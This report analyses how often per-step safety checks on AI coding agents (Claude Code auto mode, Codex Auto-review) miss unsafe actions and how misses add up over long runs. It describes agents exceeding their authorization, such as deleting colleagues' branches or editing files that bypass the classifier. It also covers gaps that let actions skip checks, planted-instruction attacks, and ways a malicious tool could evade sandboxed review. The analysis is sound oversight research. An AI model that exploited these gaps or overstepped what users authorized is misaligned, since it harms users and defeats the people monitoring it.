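# Residual failure rates of per-step safety checks in long-running AI agents

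## What a per-step safety check does and what counts as a miss

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task on a computer by reading files, running commands and sending network requests, choosing each action based on the result of the last one. A per-step safety check is a rule, a model or a person that approves or blocks one proposed action before it executes. In coding agents, users at first did this themselves by answering a prompt for each risky command. In the spring of 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI gave their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, a mode in which a second model makes most of these decisions. One reason was that people seemed to make them badly. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands,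 but a rate that high suggests that users often approve them without thinking.

A model that checks an agent's actions makes mistakes, and the agent may work for hours without anyone watching. A run is one continuous piece of work by an agent, and it consists of steps, each of which is one proposed action. The rest of this report examines what can be inferred about a run of thousands of checks from the failure rate of one check. Multiplying that rate by the number of steps gives the wrong answer because some actions never reach the check, most actions are harmless, and failures may cluster.

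### One action, from proposal to execution

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's internal incident log. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work in a code repository. Some exist only on the user's machine, while remote branches are on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern that matched the old ones and issued a command to delete them.

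In Claude Code's auto mode, a model approves actions, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the order in which decisions are made. Listing the branches only reads information, so it runs at once. For the deletion, Claude Code first checks the user's own rules. A matching "deny" rule blocks it, an "ask" rule asks the user to decide, and an "allow" rule lets it run. If no rule matches, Claude Code checks whether the action is read-only or a file edit inside the project. The deletion is neither, so it goes to the classifier, a separate model that receives the user's request and the command and decides whether the request authorizes the command. The classifier should block this deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. The agent then receives a refusal instead of the command's result, and might delete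 only local branches or ask the user which branches to remove.

A user's allow rules can let a command bypass the classifier in this sequence. For example, a user who has allowed every command beginning with `git push` has also approved deleting remote branches, because Git deletes them with a form of that command. The classifier would never receive the deletion. Anthropic warns that narrow allow rules can let a destructive argument through in this way, and offers a setting that suspends such rules for shell commands.

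If the user had named the remote branches and asked for their deletion, the same command would be safe. An action is unsafe if the stated policy forbids it or if it goes beyond what the user authorized, so nobody can recognize an unsafe action from the command alone. A miss, or false negative, occurs when an unsafe action executes, and a false alarm, or false positive, occurs when the check blocks a safe one.

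### The rates and their symbols

Five quantities connect a single check to a run. The values in the right-hand column are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Proposal rate: the probability that the agent proposes an unsafe action at a given step | 0.001 |
| c | Coverage: the share of unsafe actions that reach the check at all | 0.90 |
| m | Miss rate: the share of unsafe actions reaching the check that the check allows | 0.10 |
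| M | End-to-end miss rate: the share of all unsafe actions that execute, M = (1 − c) + cm | 0.19 |
| r | Residual rate: the probability per step that the agent proposes an unsafe action and it executes, r = qM | 0.00019 |

In this example, an unsafe action executes about once in 5,300 steps. Even a perfect check (m = 0) would leave M at 0.10, because a tenth of the unsafe actions bypass it, so more than half of the residual rate would remain. Published figures for these products mostly concern m.

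In the formula r = qM, M must also describe the unsafe actions that this agent proposes in this work. A miss rate measured on disguised attempts to steal data does not apply to over-eager deletions. q can also change, because an agent often tries another approach after a refusal.

Over a run of 10,000 steps, r = 0.00019 gives an average of 1.9 executed unsafe actions. An agent with this average could have a few failures spread across all its runs, or none in most runs and forty in an occasional bad one. The two cases differ in whether the failures are independent. Two failures are independent if knowing that one occurred does not change the probability of the other, and positively correlated if it raises that probability.

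If exactly two unsafe actions in a run reach a check with m = 0.1 and failures are independent, the check misses both with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and at least one with probability 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19. Failures may instead be correlated. For example, the check might tend to mistake an early user remark for general permission, so that after a miss on the first action the chance of a miss on the second is 0.5. Each action still gets through 10% of the time, but both get through in 5% of such runs and at least one in 15%. If the two failures always occurred together, both figures would be 10%. The average number of misses is 0.2 in all three cases, so this correlation increases the share of runs with no misses but also the average number of misses in the remaining runs.

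Several checks on the same action form a stack, and the action executes only if none of them blocks it. The joint miss rate is the share of unsafe actions that every check in the stack allows. For two checks that each miss 10% of unsafe actions, it is 1% if their misses are independent, 5% under the partial link above, and 10% if they always miss the same actions. In a stack, correlation between misses only raises the joint miss rate.

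The hazard at a step is the probability that the run's first miss happens there, given that there were no earlier misses. If steps are independent and the residual rate r is constant, the hazard is r at every step. Links between steps can make it rise or fall during the run. The effective sample size of a set of linked tests is the number of independent tests that would provide as much information. Fifty test cases that reword the same five scenarios may provide little more information than five independent tests.

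### Claude Code's auto mode

Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default starting mode for sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans. Reads skip the classifier, and so do edits to files inside the project directory. Anthropic leaves these edits unchecked because developers can review them later in version control and because checking them would constantly delay routine coding. Edits to protected paths, which include repository internals, shell start-up files and Claude Code's own settings, still go to the classifier. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as a rule that approves anything beginning with `python`.

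The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The second stage runs only if the first flags the action. It receives the same input and a request to reason carefully. It is meant to remove false alarms, but it also removes some correct ones. The classifier treats a chain of shell commands as one action, so one "step" may do several things.

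The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file (CLAUDE.md), and the agent's tool calls, except read-only lookups. A tool call is the command or request the agent issues, without any surrounding explanation. The classifier does not receive the agent's prose, so the agent cannot argue it into approving an action. It does not receive tool results either, which keeps hostile text on a web page or in a file from reaching it directly. Leaving these out also removes context. In the branch example, the classifier receives the names in the delete command but not the listing they came from, so it cannot tell whether the agent found a name in that listing or made it up.

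Anthropic has since given the classifier a little more context. The company says Claude Code now runs `git status` before a command that would discard uncommitted work and tells the classifier whether such work exists, and that developers can attach notes to a tool's result for the classifier to read. The classifier also treats limits the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", as grounds for blocking. But it has to find those limits in the transcript again at every check, and the sentence that set a limit can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space.

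A few parts of the design differ from the pattern of one verdict per action. When the classifier approves a connection to a network host, the approval covers later connections to that host until new content enters the conversation. When the agent hands work to a subagent, a second agent working under it, the classifier reviews the task description before the subagent starts, each action as it works, and its whole history when it finishes. If the final review raises a concern, the results carry a warning, but the actions have already been executed. A separate probe scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

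On 6 November 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude Code works in sessions with telemetry or feature flags off. If Anthropic's server-side check cannot examine a call, Claude Code now asks the user or denies the call instead of falling back on the built-in classifier. Users can restore the old behaviour, and sessions through the large cloud providers still work as before.

After a denial the agent keeps working, and in most sessions the only explanation it gets is the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive denials, but the total persists for the session until it triggers a pause. Unattended runs have no user to prompt. At the launch in March 2026, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. Now the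 blocked action does not execute but the agent keeps working, so the limits no longer restrict how many further attempts an unattended agent can make.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's check applies when an agent tries to act outside its sandbox, a set of limits enforced by the operating system. By default, the agent can read files, edit files in a designated folder and run local commands, but it cannot access the network. Actions within these limits run without review. For anything else, the agent must request approval, and in the mode that OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes, the request goes to a second Codex agent. Deleting remote branches requires network access, so the request in the example would go to this reviewer.

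Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a snapshot of internal use at OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Coverage, c, is the share of unsafe actions that reach the reviewer, so it can't be read from the 7.2% of all actions that did. A sandbox is supposed to make most actions inside it harmless. If nearly every dangerous action needs the network or a file outside the folder, c is close to 1. If the agent can do real damage within the folder, for instance by overwriting a day's unsaved work, c is lower. The snapshot doesn't show which is the case, and Trębacz and colleagues caution that a model hiding its intent could act inside the sandbox, out of the reviewer's view.

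The reviewer sees more than Anthropic's classifier does. It receives user messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the exact request, but never the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up with read-only access, though it rarely does. Seeing the branch listing may let the reviewer tell whose branches the agent is about to delete. But the added material can also include hostile text and the agent's own argument that the deletion is reasonable. Anthropic tried a version of its classifier that read assistant messages and tool results, and this version did worse on a set of 52 real over-eager actions. That is too few cases to settle whether the extra material would hurt a different reviewer in a different product.

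When the reviewer denies a request, Codex tells the agent why and instructs it not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. Of the seven denials in the snapshot, four led to a safer way and three to the agent stopping to ask. Codex aborts the current turn, meaning the agent's work on one user message, after three denials in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews. This rolling window is more lenient towards long runs than Anthropic's running total. An agent denied on every sixth review would never reach Codex's limit, while in an attended Claude Code session the same pattern would bring the user back in after 120 checks. A user can also approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks it again and may deny it again.

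These details come from OpenAI's documentation as of May 2026. Some may have changed, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August, as Anthropic noted when comparing the two products.

### Who decides that an action was unsafe

In the running product, the policy determines what counts as a miss. Anthropic's defaults fall into four ranked tiers. Hard denials hold whatever the user wants. Soft denials cover destructive actions that the user may still authorize. Listed exceptions override soft denials, and so does a message from the user that specifically describes the action. Companies and individual users can add to every tier. The same upload can be routine at one company and a leak at another, so m may differ between two users of the same classifier.

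Measuring m requires labels for which actions were unsafe. For the 52 real cases just mentioned, Anthropic included an action if an employee had denied it at the time or someone flagged it later, so the set omits any unsafe action that nobody noticed. In synthetic tests, the designer sets the label by writing the action to be dangerous. For its comparison of sessions from May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action, and that model can make mistakes just as the safety check can.

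A test scenario may label an action unsafe even though the policy was not meant to stop it. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 99.3% of synthetic attacks by planted instructions in three categories, and 90.2% once they also counted destructive deletions and data tampering. They say the reviewer let most of the extra cases through because they were not serious enough, and the researchers often agreed. Whether those cases count as misses depends on whether "unsafe" is defined by the scenario's label or by what the policy was meant to stop.

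A verdict of "ask a human" makes scoring harder still. Suppose 100 unsafe actions reach a check, which blocks 80, allows 5 and refers 15 to the user. The miss rate is 5% if referrals count as catches, because the check did not let those actions run, and 20% if they count as misses, because it did not block them either. Whether the referred actions run depends on the user. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, people blocked only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Users who blocked the same share would approve about 13 of the 15, making the overall miss rate 18%. But the testers were not working on their own projects and saw the dangerous prompt among routine ones, so someone who receives only rare referrals might well check more carefully. In an unattended run, nobody can approve the 15 actions, so they do not execute and the miss rate is 5%.

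A user who approves an action has arguably authorized it, which would make it no longer unsafe. This reasoning is sound if the user read the command, but less so if they clicked past it. Following each action to its end avoids most of the confusion. A referred action is then a miss only if it executes without informed consent, and the person counts as a second check with their own miss rate. A miss rate published without explaining how referrals were counted is ambiguous, by a factor of four in this example.

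## How often one check misses an unsafe action

Measuring a check's miss rate requires unsafe actions to test it on, and ordinary work produces few of them. Developers and researchers collect unsafe actions that agents actually proposed, generate dangerous actions themselves, or give an agent tasks worded so loosely that it will sometimes overstep. In the spring of 2026, these methods gave miss rates of 17%, 5.7% and 70%, respectively, for Claude Code's auto mode. All three rates can be correct because the methods test the check on very different unsafe actions.

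### Real incidents

A set of real incidents reflects what the agent tends to do wrong, but it is usually small. Anthropic had 52 real over-eager actions when it launched auto mode, and the classifier allowed 17% of them, which corresponds to 9. The 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is 8% to 30%. At a true rate of 8%, a sample of 52 would contain nine or more misses about 2.5% of the time, and at 30% it would contain nine or fewer about as often.

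The interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes the 52 actions are a random sample of the agent's unsafe actions. The set contains only actions that somebody noticed, so it probably over-represents conspicuous ones. If those are also easier for the classifier to catch, the true miss rate is higher than the rate in the sample. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage of the classifier and to choose which parts of the conversation to give the classifier. Classifiers tend to do better on cases that guided their design than on new ones.

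The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the real cases. (No whole number out of 52 gives 6.6%, so Anthropic presumably averaged several passes.) The second stage raised the miss rate to 17% by withdrawing some correct flags. It also cut false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%, or from about 85 wrong refusals per 1,000 harmless calls to 4. The miss rate of such a check depends partly on how many interruptions its developer thinks users will accept.

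### Synthetic cases

Generated cases are easy to produce, so a developer can test a large sample and rerun it after every change. They can also cover harms that no agent has caused yet. Anthropic's 1,000 synthetic cases were all attempts to send data out, often disguised, such as posting sensitive files to an outside server or putting a credential in a web address. The classifier missed 5.7% of them. The confidence interval is about 4% to 7% if the cases are independent, and wider if a generator produced them by varying a few dozen ideas. Even a large set can't be used to estimate how often an agent would attempt any of these leaks, because its designer chose the proportions.

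Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, combined the two methods in a two-week project for Anthropic by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo first shared attacks that had got past the classifier. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public, and Apollo tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had not seen. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the miss rate started at 12%, it would fall to 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02, or about 8%.

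The published fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% combines results on the unseen attacks with results on those Anthropic had worked from, so the results on the unseen attacks alone are better evidence that the improvement is general. Anthropic doesn't state how many attacks there were. It also warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers.

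Trębacz and colleagues report recall for Codex Auto-review, which is the share of unsafe actions that the reviewer denied, so m is one minus recall. Recall was 90.3% on synthetic over-eager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations, so m is 9.7%. Recall was 99.3% on planted instructions, so m is 0.7%, but only for the narrower set of attack categories. OpenAI gives no sample sizes for either. An m of 0.7% could come from one miss in 143 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of almost 4%, or from seven in 1,000, which is compatible only with rates up to about 1.4%.

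OpenAI also reports that the reviewer caught 96.1% of runs in a set called MonitoringBench [Hard], where a run counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any of its actions. The miss rate per action can be much higher than the miss rate per run. If each harmful run contained two unsafe actions and the reviewer missed each one independently 20% of the time, it would still catch 96% of the runs. A run would also count as caught if the reviewer rejected only a harmless action.

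| Check | Test cases | Number of cases | Miss rate m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | Real over-eager actions | 52 | 17% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Apollo's attacks, before and after changes | Not stated | 12%, then 7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic over-eager actions | Not stated | 9.7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Planted instructions, three categories | Not stated | 0.7% |

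The table can't be used to rank the two products because no row has results for both on the same actions. Another test compared them directly on 720 injection attempts, but it measured the agent and the check together.

### A stress test with ambiguous instructions

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 prompts similar to the request that led to the branch deletion in Anthropic's incident log. The prompts fall into four families: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. They vary in how explicit the instruction is, how many targets its wording could cover, and whether the targets are in production. They range from an instruction to cancel a single named job to a remark that some stale jobs could use attention.

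A fixed rule determines which targets each prompt authorizes, based on the ticket number, the owner and the environment. An action that touches any other target is unsafe. The language model Claude Opus used this rule to label the agent's actions, and a human annotator agreed with its labels on 44 of 50 sampled actions. Reversing the six disputed labels would change the main result by less than 1.5 percentage points.

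The researchers ran each prompt once, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, in isolated containers with imitation command-line tools. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode blocked 27 of the unsafe actions and let 115 run, so M was 81.0%, with a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. But 51 of the unsafe actions were edits to files inside the project, which skip the classifier. Of the 91 that reached it, the classifier allowed 64. So c = 91/142 = 0.641 and m = 64/91 = 0.703, and

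M = (1 − 0.641) + 0.641 × 0.703 = 0.359 + 0.451 = 0.810.

A perfect classifier would have reduced M only to 36%. Sending every edit to the existing classifier would have reduced it to 70%, if edits are as hard to judge as commands. With the coverage found here and Anthropic's 17% miss rate, M would be 47%. Ji and colleagues report that the classifier doesn't check 36.8% of actions, but that figure includes safe actions. M depends on the share of unsafe actions it doesn't check, which is 35.9%. The two shares are close here but could differ widely in another workload.

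In the test environment, the lists of jobs and stored objects were files inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting an object, it edited the file instead. It wasn't trying to evade the classifier. Later review in version control is a weaker safeguard when an edit immediately changes a running system. This problem may be more common in projects that manage servers or data pipelines through configuration files than in ordinary application repositories.

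*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in other products. It ran 2,500 trials on six coding agents, using 23 tasks with added malicious files and misleading instructions. In some tasks, the agent could use a permitted tool or command to perform an operation that the settings were supposed to prevent. Turning on automatic approval, which skips some or all confirmation prompts, raised the success rate of attacks from 29.2% to 95.6%. All trials used one model, GLM-5.2. The attacks were deliberate, so neither rate applies to accidental overreach.

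Chance can't explain the difference between 70% and Anthropic's 17%. The confidence interval for 64 of 91 is about 60% to 79%, while Anthropic's is 8% to 30%. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload. Anthropic's cases came from everyday development, where the agent occasionally did more than it was asked to. AmPermBench places authorized and forbidden targets next to each other under nearly identical names, in tasks designed to make the agent confuse them. The same classifier can miss 17% of unsafe actions in everyday development and 70% in AmPermBench. AmPermBench also covers only one kind of danger, exceeding the scope of a request, and its results are for the product as it was in April 2026, before Anthropic gave the classifier more context.

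### Why the average miss rate can mislead

Suppose that unsafe actions fall into kinds, such as data leaks and over-broad deletions. At each step, the agent proposes an unsafe action of kind k with probability q_k, and a share M_k of those actions executes. The residual rate is the sum over all kinds:

r = Σ q_k M_k.

This can still be written as r = qM, but only if M weights each kind of unsafe action by how often the agent proposes it, so that M = Σ (q_k / q) M_k. The average on a test set is Σ w_k M_k, where w_k is the share of test cases that are of kind k. The true M exceeds the test average by Σ (q_k / q − w_k) M_k, which is positive if the kinds the check misses most often make up a larger share of the agent's unsafe proposals than of the test set.

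For example, a check might miss 2% of data leaks and 40% of over-broad deletions. A test with equal numbers of both gives an average of 21%. If 95% of an agent's unsafe proposals are deletions, the check's true M is 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.02, or 38%. If 95% are leaks, the same check has an M of about 4%.

The counts that Ji and colleagues published show this within a single benchmark:

| Task family | Unsafe actions | Coverage c | Miss rate m | End-to-end M |
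|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 42% | 83% | 93% |
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 94% | 50% | 53% |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 100% | 77% | 77% |
| Restarting services | 4 | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| All | 142 | 64% | 70% | 81% |

More than half of the unsafe actions came from the family with the worst coverage and the highest miss rate. If each family had contributed the same number of unsafe actions, M would be 75%. For an agent that only cancelled jobs, M would be 53%. The row for services is based on only four actions, so it provides very little evidence.

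Agents may be especially likely to propose the kinds of unsafe action that checks miss. Developers train agents to avoid blatant harm, so the unsafe actions that remain tend to look reasonable, and a check is more likely to allow those. A refusal can also push the agent to try other methods until one gets through. But some unsafe actions are easy to catch. In one incident at Anthropic, the agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand computing units, and the classifier stopped it. An agent whose mistakes are mostly this crude would have a lower M than a test full of subtle cases suggests. Anthropic gives a single figure for its 52 real actions, so outsiders can't reweight it to match the mix of actions their own agents propose.

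### Ambiguous consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as overwriting shared history or deleting something, but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not asked it to overwrite the branch's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as standing permission. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

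The stress test is consistent with this account. Counting edits that bypassed the classifier, the miss rate was 94% for requests that named a single target and 78% for requests that covered many. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier looks for broad operations and so lets through a precise command aimed at the wrong person's branch. They caution that the mix of tasks differs between the two groups, and that the pattern is weaker and uneven within a family. When the targets were in production, the classifier blocked more actions, both safe and unsafe: M fell from 88% to 75%, while false alarms among all safe actions rose from 9% to 35%.

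*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests consent directly by giving each scenario four authorization contexts. Its 160 test inputs come from only 40 scenarios, so the paper warns against treating them as independent. Three systems judged both inputs correctly in 4, 23 and 20 of 24 linked pairs. Some checks therefore make far fewer of these errors than others, at least on cases this clear. The requests in AmPermBench are vaguer and may leave even a careful reader unsure.

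### Effects that the command text does not show

The command `make clean && make` runs the instructions listed under "clean" in the project's Makefile, then rebuilds the program. Those instructions could remove old build files in one project and delete the source code and its history in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show the limits of a check that reads only text.

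If the safe and unsafe versions of an action look identical to a check, it must block both equally often. The share of safe actions it blocks (false alarms) and the share of unsafe actions it allows (misses) then add up to 100%, so a stricter check misses less only by raising more false alarms. The classifier in AmPermBench came close to this, blocking 30% of the unsafe actions that reached it and 32% of the safe ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. The 32% figure is somewhat inflated because the agent often retried blocked commands one target at a time. Some of the information the classifier lacked was in tool results that Anthropic withholds from it, such as the list of existing jobs.

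Wu and colleagues propose CAPER, a check that runs a command before deciding whether to keep the result. CAPER saves a copy of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network off, and records what it does. It condenses the record into a short report of files changed, secrets read, connections attempted and output. A language model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If it refuses, CAPER restores the saved copy and sends the agent the reason.

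To test this, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a requested tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, and 102 "safe twins" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. In Claude Code, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with auto mode's checking procedure, compared with 6.9% when CAPER replaced it. CAPER wrongly blocked only 2.0% of the safe twins. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash and the classifier was GPT-5.6 Luna, so the 62.7% rate was not measured on the models that Anthropic ships. The rate also depends on what the agent proposes, not just on m.

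Another experiment tested whether predicting a command's effects could replace running it. When the approving model had to predict the effects from the files, only 3.9% of dangerous tasks ended in harm, but it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When it received a report of the observed effects, in CAPER's own setup outside Claude Code, 7.8% of dangerous tasks ended in harm and it blocked 1.0% of the twins. A weaker approving model also blocked far fewer twins once it had the report, but the share of tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, suggesting that evidence about effects helps only if the model can interpret it.

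The researchers designed these tasks around hidden effects, so the results exaggerate how much observation would help in everyday use. On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, replacing auto mode's classifier with CAPER reduced harmful outcomes only from 14.8% to 10.0%. CAPER turns the network off because it can't undo network requests, and a malicious tool could evade it by detecting the test environment or delaying the harm. CAPER also covers only shell commands, so it would miss unsafe file edits like those in AmPermBench.

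### Agents and checks that make similar errors

When Anthropic described auto mode, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model as the agent in AmPermBench. An agent may delete a colleague's branch because it interprets "clean up my stale branches" as including that branch, and a second copy of the same model might well make the same mistake. The check would then be weakest on the kinds of action that the agent proposes most, which would raise Σ q_k M_k even if the average miss rate were low.

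Other features of the design counteract this. The classifier has instructions to treat anything the user did not request as unauthorized, and it never receives the agent's reasons. Trębacz and colleagues add that an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat the approval boundary as an obstacle, whereas a separate reviewer only decides whether the action should run. Two copies of the same model can therefore behave differently in the two roles.

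AmPermBench tested only one agent with one classifier, so it doesn't show how much of the 70% comes from similarity. To find out, researchers would have to give the same proposed actions to checks built on different models and see whether the agent's own model misses more of them. A check built on a different model can still miss unsafe actions. In the CAPER experiments, auto mode's procedure let most of the hidden deletions through even though the agent and the classifier came from different developers.

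### How often agents propose unsafe actions

The proposal rate q has received much less attention than m, although r depends equally on both. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) give one estimate in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They audited 2,518 recorded runs on software, terminal and biology tasks and flagged 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk.

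In the paper, the 1,851 terminal runs average 33 steps, the 565 software runs 28 and the 102 biology runs 10, for a total of about 78,000 steps. Dividing 65 by 78,000 gives a q of roughly 0.0008, or one unsafe action in 1,200 steps. This assumes that the runs had no check, so the agent executed every action it proposed. If a check is active, counting executed actions gives r instead. For example, *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) excludes proposed and blocked actions from its rate of unsafe behaviour, so its results can't be used as estimates of q.

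The figure of 65 depends heavily on how the researchers searched. They describe using a keyword scan to propose candidates and a language model to judge each one in the context of the whole run. They also report that a simple pattern search misses 77% of the flagged actions. That search alone would have found about 15 and put q at one in 5,200. If the keyword scan overlooked other dangerous actions, the true number is above 65. Results also depend on which model does the judging. Rahman and colleagues used two models whose judgments differed, so they report that between 3 and 14 of the runs that solved their task also included a destructive, irreversible action.

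Such an estimate is sensitive to small judging errors because unsafe steps are rare. If a share q of steps is unsafe, and a judge recognizes a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, it flags qs + (1 − q)f of all steps. With f at 1 in 2,000, a judge reading 78,000 steps would produce about 39 false flags, so only 26 of its 65 flags would be real. If it also recognized only half of the unsafe steps, the real total would be 52. False flags raise the estimate and missed unsafe steps lower it, so a plausible total is not evidence that either error is small.

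One remedy is to measure s and f on runs that people have labelled, then use them to correct the judge's counts for other agents. But *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates can change with the length of a run, the number of tool calls and the type of failure, which all differ between agents. In that paper, correcting one web agent's success rate with the judge's error rates on other agents gave results that were off by between −0.186 and +0.097. These numbers don't carry over directly to unsafe actions, which are much rarer than successes, but an error of 0.001 in the correction would be larger than the whole estimate of q.

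Even a perfect judge would find different values of q in different situations. *AURA-Eval* (2026) gives a model the beginning of a run and asks for its next action, with a safe way forward in only some versions. Every model it tested was substantially more unsafe when there was no safe option. Many of the 65 actions in the audit by Rahman and colleagues also occurred under pressure, when an agent late in a long run deleted files or freed resources to keep going. In AmPermBench, 142 of the 253 actions that changed something (56%) were unsafe. That figure excludes steps that only read information, so it isn't quite the same quantity, but it is so high mainly because the tasks make mistakes likely.

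With q at one in 1,200, if every unsafe action reached the check and the check missed 17% of them, an unsafe action would execute about once in 7,000 steps. With the M of 81% from the stress test, it would execute about once in 1,500 steps. Both estimates combine a q from one set of agents and tasks with an M from another, so they give an order of magnitude at best. A better estimate would require measuring q and M on the same agent doing the same work, and counting the actions that never reach the check.

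## How a small miss rate adds up over many steps

If an unsafe action executes once in 7,000 steps on average, a run of ten steps will almost certainly avoid one, but a run of 10,000 steps probably won't. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. By contrast, OpenAI notes in a description of Codex that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to one user message.

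### The chance of at least one executed unsafe action

At each step, an unsafe action executes with probability r, the residual rate, and none does with probability 1 − r. If r is the same at every step and the steps are independent, a run of n steps has none with probability (1 − r)^n. The chance of at least one executed unsafe action is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − r)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−nr).

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − r is almost exactly −r when r is small. For r = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, the exact formula gives 63.214% and the approximation 63.212%.

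P therefore depends almost entirely on nr, the average number of unsafe actions executed in n steps. When nr is well below 1, P is about equal to nr. P reaches 50% when nr is 0.69 and 95% when nr is 3.

| Residual rate r | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
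| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The rough estimates at the end of the previous section are worse than any row of this table. A miss rate of one in 7,000 gives a 13% chance of at least one miss over 1,000 steps and 76% over 10,000. A rate of one in 1,500 raises those chances to about 49% and 99.9%.

Wang and colleagues give the same calculation for ordinary errors: an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than a 50% chance of getting 69 steps in a row right. They call this only a baseline, partly because an agent can make a mistake, correct it and still finish the task. Later correction helps less with safety, because P counts unsafe actions that have already executed, and an agent can't take back a message it has sent.

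### How low the rate must be

Solving the formula for r gives the rate that a chosen level of risk requires:

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n) ≈ −ln(1 − P) / n.

For a 1% chance over 100,000 steps, r must be about 0.01005/100,000, or one in ten million.

Since r = qM, this limits the end-to-end miss rate M once the proposal rate q is known. If the agent proposes an unsafe action once in 1,200 steps, no more than one in 8,300 of those actions may execute. The lowest miss rate in the previous section, 0.7% for one set of planted instructions, is 58 times that limit. Even a perfect check would not be enough if more than one unsafe action in 8,300 bypassed it.

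Reducing how often the agent proposes unsafe actions helps as much as reducing the check's miss rate by the same factor. If M stays at 17%, the agent can propose an unsafe action at most once in 1.7 million steps. Starting from a q of one in 1,200 and an M of 17%, r has to fall by a factor of about 1,400. Making both q and M 38 times smaller would achieve this.

The formula also gives the longest run that keeps the risk within a chosen limit. At a rate of one in 7,000 steps, the chance of an executed unsafe action reaches 1% after about 70 steps and 50% after about 4,900. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) derives the same ratio for task success. If the failure rate is constant, the tasks an agent completes 99% of the time are about 1/70 as long as those it completes half the time. Raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% shortens the tasks by another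 factor of ten.

### What holds without independence

If an agent takes n steps and r is the average rate of executed unsafe actions per step, the average number of executed unsafe actions is nr, even if the steps depend on one another. Each step counts as 1 if an unsafe action executes and 0 otherwise, so its average count is the rate at that step. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, so the average total is the sum of the n rates, which is nr.

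An upper limit on P follows. Every run with an executed unsafe action adds at least 1 to the total, so the share of such runs can't exceed the average total:

P ≤ nr.

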